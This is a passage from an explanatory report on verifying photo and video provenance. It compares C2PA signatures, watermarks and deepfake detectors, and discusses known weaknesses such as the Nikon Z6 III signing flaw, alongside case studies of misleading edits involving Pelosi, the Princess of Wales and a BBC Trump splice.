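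The attached manifest can be present with a matching hash, present with a mismatched hash, or missing. A watermark or fingerprint can lead to a stored manifest that matches the file, to one that doesn't, or to an empty entry. The tool may also find no watermark or fingerprint match, or be unable to run the check. Allowing for attacks and errors, the researchers listed 60 possible combinations, which fall into five groups:

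| What the tool finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attached manifest with a matching hash | 16 | High |
| No matching attached manifest, but a watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a matching hash | 4 | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest with a mismatched hash | 10 | Low |
| No matching attached manifest and no stored manifest through a watermark, but a fingerprint match | 18 | Lowest |
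| No usable result from any method | 12 | None |

All 20 high-confidence combinations depend on an exact hash match with a signed manifest. The watermark serves only to find the manifest when the attached one is missing or wrong. In two of the four watermark cases, the attached manifest's hash doesn't match the file, but the stored manifest's hash does. This suggests that someone has swapped the manifest, and the watermark makes the swap detectable.

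When the watermark leads to a manifest whose hash doesn't match the file, the tool can detect that the file differs from the signed version, but not how. A platform may have recompressed the video, or a forger may have repainted the banner. Someone may also have copied the watermark from a genuine video into an unrelated one, which Young and colleagues consider difficult but possible. The decoder would then read a valid number and retrieve a valid manifest for the wrong video. A fingerprint match makes a copied watermark less likely, but it doesn't rule out a small edit that changes the meaning, so the researchers rate this combination low too.

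Some of the other ratings are harder to justify. In eight combinations outside the high-confidence group, the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. Young and colleagues rate these low or lowest and class them as possible matches that a person needs to review. Yet they say full confidence comes from the exact hash match, and the match is just as exact when a fingerprint finds the manifest. One reason for caution is that several of these combinations should rarely occur without an error or an attack. For example, an exact copy of a watermarked file should contain a readable watermark.

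The 20 in 60 is a count of possible outcomes, so it doesn't mean that a third of videos would pass. Young and colleagues expect that, until signing is more common, most files will have no record that any of the methods can find.

They recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that companies give investigators access to the weaker ones. This would prevent many misleading displays, but it would also hide the result in the case where people most often want a watermark. When a platform strips the manifest from the protest video and recompresses it, the watermark may well survive, but the hash will not match, so a public tool that followed the recommendation would show the viewer nothing.

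Platforms could avoid this by checking the manifest when the video arrives, before recompressing it, and then signing a new manifest that lists the upload as the parent. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding manifests when they transform media after upload. The new manifest's hash would match the recompressed file, but viewers would have to trust that the platform had changed nothing else.

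## Who signs the record, and how a false record can pass

A matching hash shows only that a video is the one somebody signed. Viewers also have to trust the signer, whether it is a camera, an editing program or a platform that re-signs uploads. C2PA tries to justify that trust by restricting who can get a certificate. A false record can still pass if an approved product signs something it shouldn't, or if a checking tool accepts a certificate that its issuer has withdrawn.

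### From the signing key to the checking tool

*How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google's Pixel 10 phones get their certificates. The phone creates a key pair inside a security chip built to resist attempts to copy or alter keys, then asks Google's certificate authority to certify the public key. It also sends evidence from its hardware, which the authority uses to confirm that the phone is genuine, that it started an approved version of Android, and that the request comes from the registered camera app. The evidence also shows how recently the phone received security updates. If the checks pass, the authority issues a certificate. The app uses each certificate for only one photo, so that nobody can link a person's pictures by comparing keys.

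A checking tool follows the chain from the certificate in the file to an authority on C2PA's trust list. Google makes the phone and the app and also runs the authority, so its own checks are an important part of what a viewer relies on.

Owners of Nikon's Z6 III apply for a certificate through the company's online service and load it onto the camera. Canon (2026) announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates and checks the history of pictures from two of its camera models, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Companies can also use an independent authority such as SSL.com, which began selling certificates for conforming products in February 2026, according to its press release *SSL Begins Issuing Production-Ready C2PA-Conformant Certificates* (2026).

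Certificates expire, so keeping a file verifiable requires proof of when it was signed. The signing program can send a hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed date and time. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* compares this to using a notary. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for these authorities. A camera with no connection can't reach a time-stamping authority, so the Pixel 10 produces its own timestamps from a protected clock that the user can't reset. The clock synchronises when the phone is online and keeps running offline until the phone is switched off.

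C2PA's current trust list is fairly new. Early products used an interim list, which C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Certificates on the interim list remain usable until they expire, and checking tools may use both lists if they show users which one applied. In early 2026 the public Verify tool still used the interim list.

### The conformance program

A product must pass C2PA's conformance program to get a certificate from an authority on the official list. C2PA soft-launched the program in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The program covers products that create Content Credentials, products that check them, and certificate authorities.

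According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, applicants sign a legal agreement, submit diagrams and documents, and answer questions from the program's staff. Makers of signing products must describe how they generate and store keys and how they prevent misuse. C2PA publishes a list of the products it accepts.

Each signing product has one of two assurance levels, which show how confident others can be that its signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. Level 2 requires stricter controls, including hardware-backed security, according to SSL.com's guide *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*. The Pixel 10's camera app was the first to reach it. The authority writes the level into the certificate, where a checking tool can read it. A device may receive a lower level than its product's maximum. The level concerns the product's security, so a photographer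 can still stage a scene with a Level 2 camera.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, argue that the program offers less assurance than it appears to, because certification relies largely on applicants' own reports, nobody examines the product's functions or source code, and the program sets no security requirements for checking tools. The researchers found conforming tools that gave opposite answers about the same file, so at least one must have been wrong, although the Content Authenticity Initiative describes a conforming checking tool as one that produces correct results.

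### Why offline cameras need secure hardware

Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device can't provide high-confidence provenance. When a company generates and signs media on its own servers, its administrators control the software, and the user has no access to the key. But the owner of a camera or laptop may be the forger, and on most computers the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest.

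Many devices have hardware that prevents anyone from copying a signing key, but there is much less protection against an unauthorised program using the key on the device. A forger could use such a program to sign a false record, and a checking tool would find nothing wrong.

Young and colleagues therefore recommend using a secure enclave, a part of the hardware isolated from other programs and from the owner, to write the manifest as well as to store the key and sign. The path from the sensor to the enclave also needs protection. If someone can substitute another picture along that path, the enclave will put a valid signature on the wrong picture.

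This is feasible on current phones because Android and iOS can detect whether someone has removed the system's restrictions and confirm that the expected program is running unmodified. It is much harder on PCs, where developers would have to redesign most applications and run parts of them inside an enclave. Signing everything on a company's servers isn't a full alternative, since people filming in dangerous places may not have a reliable connection or may not want to use one.

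For devices without strong protection, the researchers suggest certificates that show the security level, which version 2.3 of the standard allows, and displays that discourage viewers from relying too much on weakly protected records. When they wrote in January 2026, C2PA had no guidance on how such a display should look. Without such a display, a video signed in an enclave and one signed on a hacked laptop could look equally trustworthy.

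Even a perfectly secure camera will sign a picture of a screen. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* can check whether the subject was a three-dimensional scene or a flat image on a display. As of December 2026, the service supports still images but not video.

### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. Nikon (2025) told users that they could prove a photo was taken with a Nikon camera and, if they then edited it in C2PA software, "that no misleading edits have been made". No edit record can prove that an edit isn't misleading. The claim about the photo's origin was also in doubt by 4 September, when Nikon confirmed a fault.

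The photographer Adam Horshack discovered that the Nikon Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode could be used to make the camera sign image data from another source. He first had his camera sign a photo from a second Z6 III that had no certificate. Later that month he had it sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of that image, not a photo of it on a screen, and an online checking tool accepted it.

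Horshack got the camera to sign a picture that had not come from its sensor, without breaking any cryptography or extracting the key. The camera used its own key, the hash matched the picture, and the certificate was genuine. Keeping the key in a secure chip would not have helped, because the fault was that the camera let such a picture reach the signing step.

Nikon suspended the service and later emailed registered users to say it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension. It warned that the credentials on pictures signed with those certificates could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Nikon Rumors reprinted the email in *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. The invalidation applied to pictures by photographers who had used the feature honestly as well as to Horshack's picture of a pug.

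After the suspension, a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until it next connected to Nikon's online service and deleted the certificate.

Revoking the certificates makes the false images fail a check only if the checking tool looks up whether a certificate has been revoked, and PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not do this by default. When Horshack forced them to, his images failed, and he asked the developers of one widely used tool to make this the default. Meanwhile, other checking sites still accepted the false images, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

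The problem remained after the news coverage ended. In 2026, Golaszewski and colleagues tested one of Horshack's images with two conforming tools. Adobe's Inspect reported the signature as valid and a tool called Verifieddit reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The researchers date the revocation to November 2025, although Horshack's forced checks suggest that Nikon had already revoked at least some certificates by September.

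### A security analysis of the standard

The Nikon image was one example in a broader study by Golaszewski and colleagues from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the security firm Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several checking tools and the first version of the conformance program. They also did the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In this kind of analysis, researchers model a protocol and an attacker mathematically, then search for cases where the attacker leaves honest participants with conflicting information.

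The researchers judged C2PA against five goals. The standard promises two of them: checking tools can detect tampering with the record and changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers. The researchers added three they consider essential: the signer and the checking tool should agree on the timestamp, conforming tools should agree with each other, and a tool should detect a change to any part of the file.

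Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five. They object to how C2PA puts its parts together but accept the underlying cryptography, which they call "battle tested", so their verdict does not mean that anyone could rewrite a signed record. Much of the verdict depends on revocation, because someone who controls a compromised key can sign anything, and a tool that ignores revocation will accept it. A viewer checking a file signed with a sound key is better protected than zero out of five implies, but has no easy way to know that the key is sound.

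**Revocation.** C2PA makes checking whether a certificate has been revoked optional, to protect privacy. A tool that does check has to ask an online service about the certificate, which could reveal what file someone is viewing. Each Pixel 10 photo has its own certificate, so the query would identify the exact photo. The researchers would prefer tools to download a list of revoked certificates and search it themselves, which C2PA forbids. That would keep the search private, although one certificate per photo could make the lists very long.

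The Content Authenticity Initiative gives another reason for not checking online. A tool can accept a signature if a timestamp shows that it dates from before the certificate was revoked. This makes sense if a thief stole the key on a known date. It would not have helped with the Z6 III, whose fault was present from the feature's launch. It also requires tamper-proof timestamps.

**Timestamps.** In C2PA, the signature protects the media and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. The researchers found that an attacker could therefore replace the timestamp without detection. When they altered the timestamp of a test image, the checking tools displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. The researchers recommend recording evidence of the time in the signed assertions, where a change would break the signature.

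Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored a photo's location in a part of the file that the hash did not cover. The researchers changed the location, and ProofMode Verify, a conforming tool, displayed the false one without detecting the change. C2PA never promised to protect data excluded from the hash, and photographers sometimes need to remove a location later. But a viewer who sees a place name beside a valid signature will naturally assume that the signature covers it. The researchers propose handling later removals with additional signatures instead of leaving the location out of the hash.

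An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed provenance checks in January 2025 but failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and point out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Timestamps are meant to keep signatures valid after certificates expire, but they are optional.

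Tools disagreed about whether a signature was valid and whether AI had generated an image. The researchers blame permissive rules, the lack of code inspection, and missing information, such as the version of the standard that a manifest follows. A forger can cite whichever tool gives the more convenient answer.

Golaszewski and colleagues report that Google adopted some of their suggestions for the Pixel 10 Pro and that C2PA adopted some in version 2.3, but that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. This advice seems too sweeping for journalism if it rules out using a record as one clue among several. A picture editor who also speaks to the photographer and checks the weather on the day is much less likely to be misled by a false timestamp than a platform that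 labels millions of files automatically.

### When the watermark contradicts the manifest

A manifest can also mislead by leaving something out. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) studies images whose valid manifests omit their AI origin, while a watermark in the picture reveals it.

The researchers generated 500 images with the AI model Stable Diffusion XL and prepared four versions of each. The first had neither a watermark nor a manifest, and the second had only a PixelSeal watermark. The other two had the watermark and a signed manifest. One manifest disclosed that the model had created the image, while the other was misleading because it recorded only an edit in a photo editor and gave no digital source type. To imitate normal handling, the researchers also compressed the watermarked images, cropped them or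 simulated screenshots of them before signing them with the misleading manifest. This added 1,500 images, for a total of 3,500.

The Content Credentials Verify site described the same picture as AI-generated when it carried the accurate manifest and as edited by a human when it carried the misleading one. The site doesn't check for watermarks, so it couldn't detect that the picture's watermark contradicted the misleading manifest.

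The site did show a warning that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had signed the files with a certificate they made themselves. They argue that a certificate from a trusted authority would remove the warning. That is probably right, but they didn't show that a conforming product would produce such a file. Their misleading manifest also listed "edited" as its action, which breaks C2PA's rule that the list of actions start with "created" or "opened". The site didn't flag this, and a list that followed the rule could still have left out the AI model.

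Nemecek and colleagues propose a joint check that reads both the manifest and the watermark. It counts the watermark as present if at least 75% of its 256 bits match the expected values. If the watermark is present and a valid manifest doesn't disclose AI generation, the check reports a contradiction. The check classified all 3,500 images correctly. The decoder's accuracy was lowest after cropping, when it read 90.2% of the bits correctly.

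The perfect score was due in large part to the set-up. The researchers had embedded the watermark themselves and knew what number to expect, so once the decoder could read it, only simple logic remained. The 500 images without a watermark caused no false alarms, but none of the test images was a camera photograph with an honest manifest, so the study doesn't show how often the check would wrongly flag a newsroom's photographs.

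The joint check would have particular difficulty with legitimate AI edits. Suppose a photographer removes noise from a real picture with an AI tool that adds a watermark. An accurate manifest would use one of C2PA's "composite" codes, but the check, as the researchers describe it, looks for the code for wholly generated content, so it could report a contradiction in a truthful record. To avoid this, the check would need to distinguish watermarks on AI-generated images from those on AI-edited ones, and many watermarks may not carry enough information for that.

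Removing the watermark also defeats the check, because only the misleading manifest remains. Nemecek and colleagues consider this more dangerous than the contradiction itself. They suggest that C2PA could require signing programs to look for existing watermarks before issuing a manifest. A program could do this only for watermarks it can decode, but Young and colleagues warn against making decoders public without further safeguards, since an attacker can use a decoder's output to work out how to defeat the watermark.

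## How provenance differs from forgery detection

A signature check needs a signed record, which most videos lack. A forgery detector instead examines the picture and sound and estimates whether someone generated or altered them. It can give a result for almost any file, but the result may be wrong. Reading a watermark that an AI company embedded is a separate task, and the tools for it also make mistakes. Google updated its watermark reader after Full Fact (2026) found that the tool had described five apparently real images as "made or edited" with AI.

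### What detectors look for

A camera's sensor and internal processing leave a faint pattern of noise across every frame. If a forger pastes in a face from another source, the noise around the face may not match the rest of the picture. Generative models leave their own patterns, mostly in the finest detail, when they enlarge and clean up a rough picture to make the finished frame. A detector called WaveRep looks for these patterns.

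Compression also leaves traces. The H.264 format stores some frames whole and others as changes from neighbouring frames. Forensic analysts have long used the arrangement of these frames to tell whether someone compressed a video twice, as Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *Where the Real Clips Came From*. But a second compression shows only that someone saved the video again, which happens after almost every edit and upload.

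Other detectors compare frames with each other. D3, for example, checks whether the changes from frame to frame speed up and slow down as they do in real footage. Detectors for lip-sync deepfakes compare mouth movements with speech sounds. A speaker's lips should close on a "b" or a "p", but in a poor deepfake they may not.

Many current detectors are neural networks trained to classify videos using thousands of real and fake examples. They learn whatever separates the two groups, which may have nothing to do with forgery. In a large public test set called GenVidBench, Cakiroglu and colleagues could separate real from generated clips almost perfectly by counting the frames of each type in a file, without examining the pixels. The real clips were longer and ran at a higher frame rate. A detector that learned this shortcut would score very well on GenVidBench but fail elsewhere.

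Classifiers also go out of date. *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector with an AUC over 99.8% on deepfakes from its own period. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so guessing would give 50%. The share of deepfakes that such detectors caught fell by more than 30% when the deepfakes were made with techniques from six months later. In *DF26* (2026), two detectors that compare frames had AUCs of 94.3% and 92.3% on an established test set, but 49.8% and 63.1% on the paper's own.

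### An estimate and an exact check

Suppose a detector gives the newsroom's protest video a score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone has to decide what score triggers a warning. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real footage. A score of 0.7 also doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance that the video is fake, because that chance depends in part on how common fakes are among the videos checked.

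A signature check tests whether the covered data match the signed record. It needs no threshold, and its result doesn't depend on how good video generators become. However, a fault like the one in the Nikon Z6 III can still put a valid signature on a false picture.

Signatures are much better than detectors at defending genuine footage. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI generator to make a near-identical copy of a real picture. A detector correctly identifies the copy as synthetic, and the attacker uses that result to discredit the original. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against this attack.

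### Tests on circulating video

The most direct way to test a detector is to use videos that people have shared. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,036 videos from 2024 that social media users, journalists and others had suspected of being AI-made. Analysts judged 964 fake. The best commercial video detector classified 78% of the videos correctly. Its published scores imply that it missed 23% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 21% of the real videos.

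Free detectors did worse. The best of the three video models, GenConViT, missed half of the fakes and wrongly flagged 31% of the real videos as fake. Its AUC was 63%, compared with 96% on the data its developers had used. Two models that compare sound with picture had AUCs of 58% and 42%. They had scored between 84.5% and 98% on older test sets.

The analysts disagreed about only 6.6% of the videos in a sample, so Chandra and colleagues infer that detectors should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy. This seems optimistic, because the analysts could look up where a video came from, while most detectors had only the file.

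*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial detection tools in September 2025 on 173 political videos from social media. Incode was right 77.3% of the time on the videos it accepted, AI or Not 75.1% and Hive Moderation 44.5%. All three did worse than a program that always answered "fake", which would have been right 81.5% of the time because 141 of the videos were fake.

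A more accurate detector can still wrongly flag more genuine videos. The published rates imply that AI or Not missed 24 fakes and wrongly flagged 19 of the 32 genuine videos, while Hive Moderation missed 93 fakes but wrongly flagged only three genuine videos. These false-alarm rates are rough because there were so few genuine videos, but a newsroom worried about discrediting real footage might reasonably prefer Hive Moderation, even though it had the lowest accuracy.

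### The effect of sharing and harmless processing

Newer studies create their own fakes and then imitate what happens when people share them. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 publicly available detectors on 10,000 videos, about 70% of them made or altered with recent AI models. They recompressed every video between 1 and 20 times, using settings measured on platforms such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X. When set to flag 1% of the real videos, no detector caught more than 15% of the fakes.

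WaveRep did best at that threshold, catching 14.1%. Its AUC was 93% before recompression but fell close to 50% within five rounds, because compression discards the fine detail that contains the generators' patterns. Recompression barely affected D3, whose AUC stayed near 69%, but at its normal setting D3 flagged 44% of the real videos.

Resizing a video or adding a news badge can also make generated footage harder to detect. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested AI models trained to spot generated video. Across five set-ups, the models caught an average of 46.0% of the generated clips, but only 29.9% after a change of format. Adding a news badge as well cut the rate to 14.0%, although the scene was the same. When the researchers also halved the width and height and lowered the frame rate, the models caught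 1.4%.

Harmless processing can also cause false alarms. Cakiroglu and colleagues built simple classifiers from several detectors' measurements and set each to flag 5% of a set of real clips. One classifier used ReStraV, which tracks how smoothly a video's content changes over time. When they converted the same clips to eight frames per second, that classifier flagged 72% of them. At low frame rates, ReStraV samples some frames more than once, which distorts its measurements.

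A classifier based on WaveRep was sensitive to the file format. It flagged about a quarter of the real clips in one collection of older MPEG-4 files, but no more than 6% after conversion to H.264.

Resetting the threshold with real videos from the new source brought false alarms back to about 5%. After the reset, ReStraV's classifier caught 22% of generated clips instead of 39%, while WaveRep's still caught 93%. A news agency that always receives footage in the same format could reset its threshold this way, but a platform that accepts uploads from everywhere has no single source to adjust to.

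Forgery detectors can flag even unprocessed footage as fake. Liu and colleagues' test videos included real footage with autofocus that kept readjusting, colour fringes, grain from low light, and the skewing that many cameras produce when something moves fast. The detector D3's false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on these videos than on other real ones. A bystander filming a protest at night on a phone could easily produce several of these faults in one clip.

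### Traces of alteration without deceit

Ordinary edits can erase the traces that detectors rely on. *Realism to Deception* (2025) found that tools for removing noise, restoring detail and smoothing skin can hide the signs of a deepfake and can also add traces to authentic footage. According to *Deceptive Beauty* (2025), a beauty filter can make some detectors mistake real faces for fakes and others mistake fakes for real faces.

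The newsroom's AI denoiser removes much of the camera's own noise and fills in fine detail with a model's output. If a detector flagged the clip as altered by a model, the flag would be accurate, but a viewer would be wrong to conclude from it that nobody had protested.

Partial edits are also difficult to detect, because many detectors assume that a video is fake throughout and that any forgery is in the face. Chandra and colleagues found that free detectors were 31% less accurate on videos that mixed real and altered faces, and 17.4% less accurate when the alteration was outside the face, such as in an object or the location. A repainted banner in the protest video would be an alteration of the second kind.

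Tests of forgery detectors label videos real or fake in ways that don't always match whether the videos are honest or deceptive. Chandra and colleagues counted a video as real if every clip in it was real, even if it was heavily edited or presented misleadingly. They labelled many videos with filters and effects "unknown" and excluded them, so the published accuracy mostly doesn't reflect performance on such videos. Liu and colleagues counted real footage as AI-manipulated if a model had changed its lighting. They kept these videos to 3% of the fakes, partly because relighting has little potential for harm.

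Young and colleagues expect cosmetic changes to become harder to separate from editorial ones as phones and editing programs apply AI improvements to most media. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) gives AI subtitles, corrected voices and enhanced lighting as examples. Better detectors would find more of these changes, whether or not they are harmless.

### A base-rate example

The number of honest videos that a detector flags depends heavily on how rare deceptive ones are. Suppose people upload 10,000 edited clips to a platform, of which 100 are deceptive and 9,900 are honest. These numbers are hypothetical. For each deceptive clip it finds, a detector flags this many honest ones:

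(9,900 × false-alarm rate) ÷ (100 × share of deceptive clips caught)

The first row of the table uses invented rates for a fairly good detector. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, the level that *CivicBench* (2026) uses because fact-checkers can follow up only a few false alarms. The other two rows use rates from the tests above, on the assumption that those rates would apply to these clips.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Share caught | Honest clips flagged | Deceptive clips found | Honest clips flagged per deceptive clip found |
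|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 5% | 80% | 495 | 80 | 6 |
| Best commercial tool on the 2024 videos | 21% | 77% | 2,079 | 77 | 27 |
| WaveRep on recompressed videos, strict threshold | 1% | 14% | 99 | 14 | 7 |

WaveRep's strict threshold keeps the number of false alarms low, but 86 of the 100 deceptive clips get through.

Suppose that 1,000 of the honest clips contain an AI edit such as denoising, that all 100 deceptive clips are AI-made, and that a detector recognises AI alteration without error. It would flag all 1,100 clips, ten honest ones for each deceptive one. No technical improvement would reduce that number, because every flagged clip was in fact made or altered with AI.

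The ratio of correct to false flags is much better when people already have reason to suspect a clip. If fact-checkers receive 200 doubtful clips and half are deceptive, the hypothetical detector finds 80 deceptive clips and wrongly flags five honest ones. Detectors are therefore better suited to helping investigators than to labelling every upload automatically.

### Four files compared

The two methods often give different kinds of answer about the same video:

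| File | Signature check | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine footage, unsigned | No record, so no result | Probably a low score, but compression or camera faults may cause a false alarm |
| Edited footage with a valid signature | Identifies the signer and lists the reported edits | May give a high score, especially after AI edits, usually without identifying the edit |
| Generated video without its record or watermark | No record, so no result | May give a high score, but less reliably for a new generator or a recompressed copy |
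| Genuine footage with a false caption | Valid if someone signed the footage; otherwise no result | Probably a low score |

A signature check gives the same result for the unsigned genuine footage and the generated video, so only a detector might tell them apart. The record is more useful for the edited footage, since it can explain a high detector score that would otherwise look like evidence of forgery.

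Even when both methods work perfectly, the false caption can mislead a viewer, who might take a valid signature or a low forgery score as support for it.

### How investigators combine the methods

Investigators usually start with a video's source. Chandra and colleagues' analysts used reverse image search, which finds other copies of a picture online, and searched for quotations from the video. They compared clips with full-length originals, looked for published fact-checks and considered how trustworthy each source was. They also looked for visible signs of AI, such as poorly synchronised lips.

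Looking closely is not enough by itself. In Liang and colleagues' study, reviewers judged real crisis footage to be AI-generated 22.8% of the time.

The analysts never relied on audio detectors alone. When they could not trace a recording, they called it fake only if at least two commercial detectors flagged it as fake and there was another reason for doubt, such as a synthetic sound or an implausible statement.

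Young and colleagues also recommend detectors as a supplement, mainly for forensic experts who know how the tools fail. They estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be right about 95% of the time when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the detector. They warn that people trust a detector more as it improves, so the fakes it still misses can do more damage. They still see detectors as the main defence against fakes from open-source models, which may carry no record or watermark.

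Suppose an investigator runs a detector on the newsroom's protest video and gets a high score. The signed record lists AI denoising, which could explain it. The investigator can ask the newsroom for the camera original, check its signature and run the detector on it. If the original gets a low score, the denoiser is the most likely cause. If the detector marks only one banner as suspicious, the investigator can compare the banner in the two versions. The original also contains the 55 seconds that the editor cut, which no detector could recover from the published clip.

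## Why an edit log cannot tell honest editing from deception

Suppose the edit log of the newsroom's protest video (the list of actions in its manifests) is complete and accurate. Viewers then know that an editor kept seconds 30 to 70 of the recording, but the log entry would be the same whether the trim was ordinary, material or deceptive. If the missing footage shows people standing about, the trim was an ordinary edit, because it leaves what the footage conveys intact. If it shows the police charging before anyone threw a bottle, the trim was a material edit, because viewers of the short version get a different idea of who started the violence. If the editor cut the charge so that viewers would blame the protesters, the trim was deceptive manipulation.

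A rule based only on the edit log must classify two videos the same way if their logs are identical. So if an honest edit and a deceptive one can produce the same log, the rule will misclassify at least one of them, however well a signature protects the log.

A more detailed log would distinguish some of these pairs. At the extreme, a log could contain the whole original and every edit setting, so anyone could rebuild the published clip. But deception also depends on things outside the original and the published clip, such as the caption, what viewers already believe and what the editor intended. A comedy programme and a campaign account could post the same slowed clip of a politician with the same log, and perhaps only the campaign's followers would think it was real.

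### The same operation in honest and misleading use

| Operation | Possible log entry | Honest use | Misleading use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Right-hand third of the picture removed | Losing an empty pavement | Losing the police line that a crowd is running from |
| Changing speed | Slowed to 75% | Replaying a collision | Making a sober speaker sound drunk |
| Cutting between sentences | Seconds 12 to 19 removed | Losing a cough and a repeated question | Losing the sentence that withdraws a remark |
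| Removing noise | Enhanced, with AI | Clearing grain from a night scene | Turning a dark smudge into a weapon |
| Blurring a face | Area of the picture blurred | Protecting a witness | Hiding that an "ordinary resident" is a party official |

The numbers in an edit log are a poor measure of how serious an edit is. An editor can cut the word "not" from a sentence by removing about a fifth of a second. An editor who cuts an hour-long council meeting down to a two-minute report removes 97% of it, and the report may still be fair.

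AI noise removal is also hard to judge from an edit log, because its effect depends on the picture. With the same settings, a program might smooth a blank wall harmlessly but invent letters on a blurred street sign, and the log entry would be identical for both.

### The slowed Pelosi video

On 22 May 2019 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, spoke at a conference in Washington. A Facebook page called Politics WatchDog posted about three minutes of the event in which she seemed to slur her words. A *Washington Post* report carried by TribLive found that someone had slowed the video to about 75% of its original speed and had apparently adjusted the pitch too. Slowing alone would have lowered her voice by about five semitones. Two days after the speech, the video had at least 2.4 million views, according to Valverde (2019), *Viral video of Nancy Pelosi slowed down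 her speech*.

A complete log would have listed a speed change to 75% and a pitch correction. That would have exposed most of the trick to anyone who read the log, since the slowing caused the slurring. But neither entry alone proves deceit, because editors also slow footage for replays, and many programs correct the pitch automatically when the speed changes.

Experts who examined the clip for Valverde found stretched audio and duplicate frames. They said deliberate manipulation was harder to prove, because poor streaming or encoding might also have changed the sound. An edit log would have ruled out the streaming explanation, but it would not have refuted the page's defence that it had never claimed Pelosi was drunk and couldn't control what commenters thought.

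On 23 May President Donald Trump tweeted a different video, a Fox Business compilation of moments when Pelosi stumbled over or rephrased her words at a news conference. Her deputy chief of staff called it "doctored". Valverde found that nobody had altered her voice, although the selection showed her in the worst light. An edit log for this video would mostly have listed cuts, much like the log of any highlights reel.

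YouTube removed the slowed video while Facebook kept it, according to Mother Jones' *Facebook has Shown 2.4 Million Users a Doctored Video of Nancy Pelosi* (2019). The companies differed over what to do about the slowing, which newspapers had already reported by then, so an edit log would have added little to what either company knew.

### The Princess of Wales photograph

On 10 March 2024 Kensington Palace released a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her three children, the first official picture of her since abdominal surgery in January. The Associated Press (AP) withdrew it hours later because Princess Charlotte's left hand did not line up with her sleeve, and other news agencies followed. The princess apologised for the confusion and said she occasionally experimented with editing. There was no suggestion that the picture was fake, but the palace refused to release the original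 (Melley and Lawless, 2024, *Kate, Princess of Wales, apologizes for editing family photo*).

The photo's metadata served as a rough edit record. *Kate Middleton photo controversy* (Kindelan, 2024) reports that ABC News obtained the metadata, which showed two rounds of processing in Adobe Photoshop. This confirmed that the photo had been edited but didn't show which parts had changed.

A complete log would have been much more useful. In *Princess Kate's altered photo* (Putterman, 2024), media forensics researcher Cole Whitecotton said the picture was probably a composite of several photos, a common way to get the best version of each person. He saw nothing particularly malicious in the edits. A log could have listed each source photo with its date and shown whether the editor used generative AI. If it showed that every photo came from the same afternoon, it might have calmed some of the rumours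 about the princess's health.

An edit log would not have shown whether the editing was acceptable. Combining everyone's best expression in one picture is an ordinary edit for a family album. But a news agency distributes the picture as a record of a moment, and the moment shown in a composite never happened. The family and the agency could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same log.

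### The BBC's splice of a Trump speech

A week before the 2024 US presidential election, the BBC programme *Panorama* showed 12 seconds of the speech Trump gave on 6 January 2021, shortly before his supporters stormed the Capitol. Viewers heard him say that "we're going to walk down to the Capitol", that he would be there too, and that "we fight like hell".

In Trump's speech, nearly 55 minutes separated the passage about walking to the Capitol from the one about fighting. Turley (2026), a law professor who is strongly critical of the BBC, prints both passages in *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC*. In the earlier passage, Trump went on to say that the crowd would cheer on "our brave senators and congressmen and women". The first sentence of the clip seems to contain another cut, because in the speech "I'll be there with you" came before the mention of the Capitol.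 The clip also omitted his call to march "peacefully and patriotically".

A complete log would have shown which stretches of the recording the programme used, and therefore the gap of nearly an hour that the broadcast obscured. In its November 2025 retraction, which Press Gazette printed, the BBC accepted that the edit "unintentionally created the impression" of one continuous passage, and that this gave the mistaken impression of a direct call for violent action. A viewer who checked the log would have avoided the first false impression and perhaps the second.

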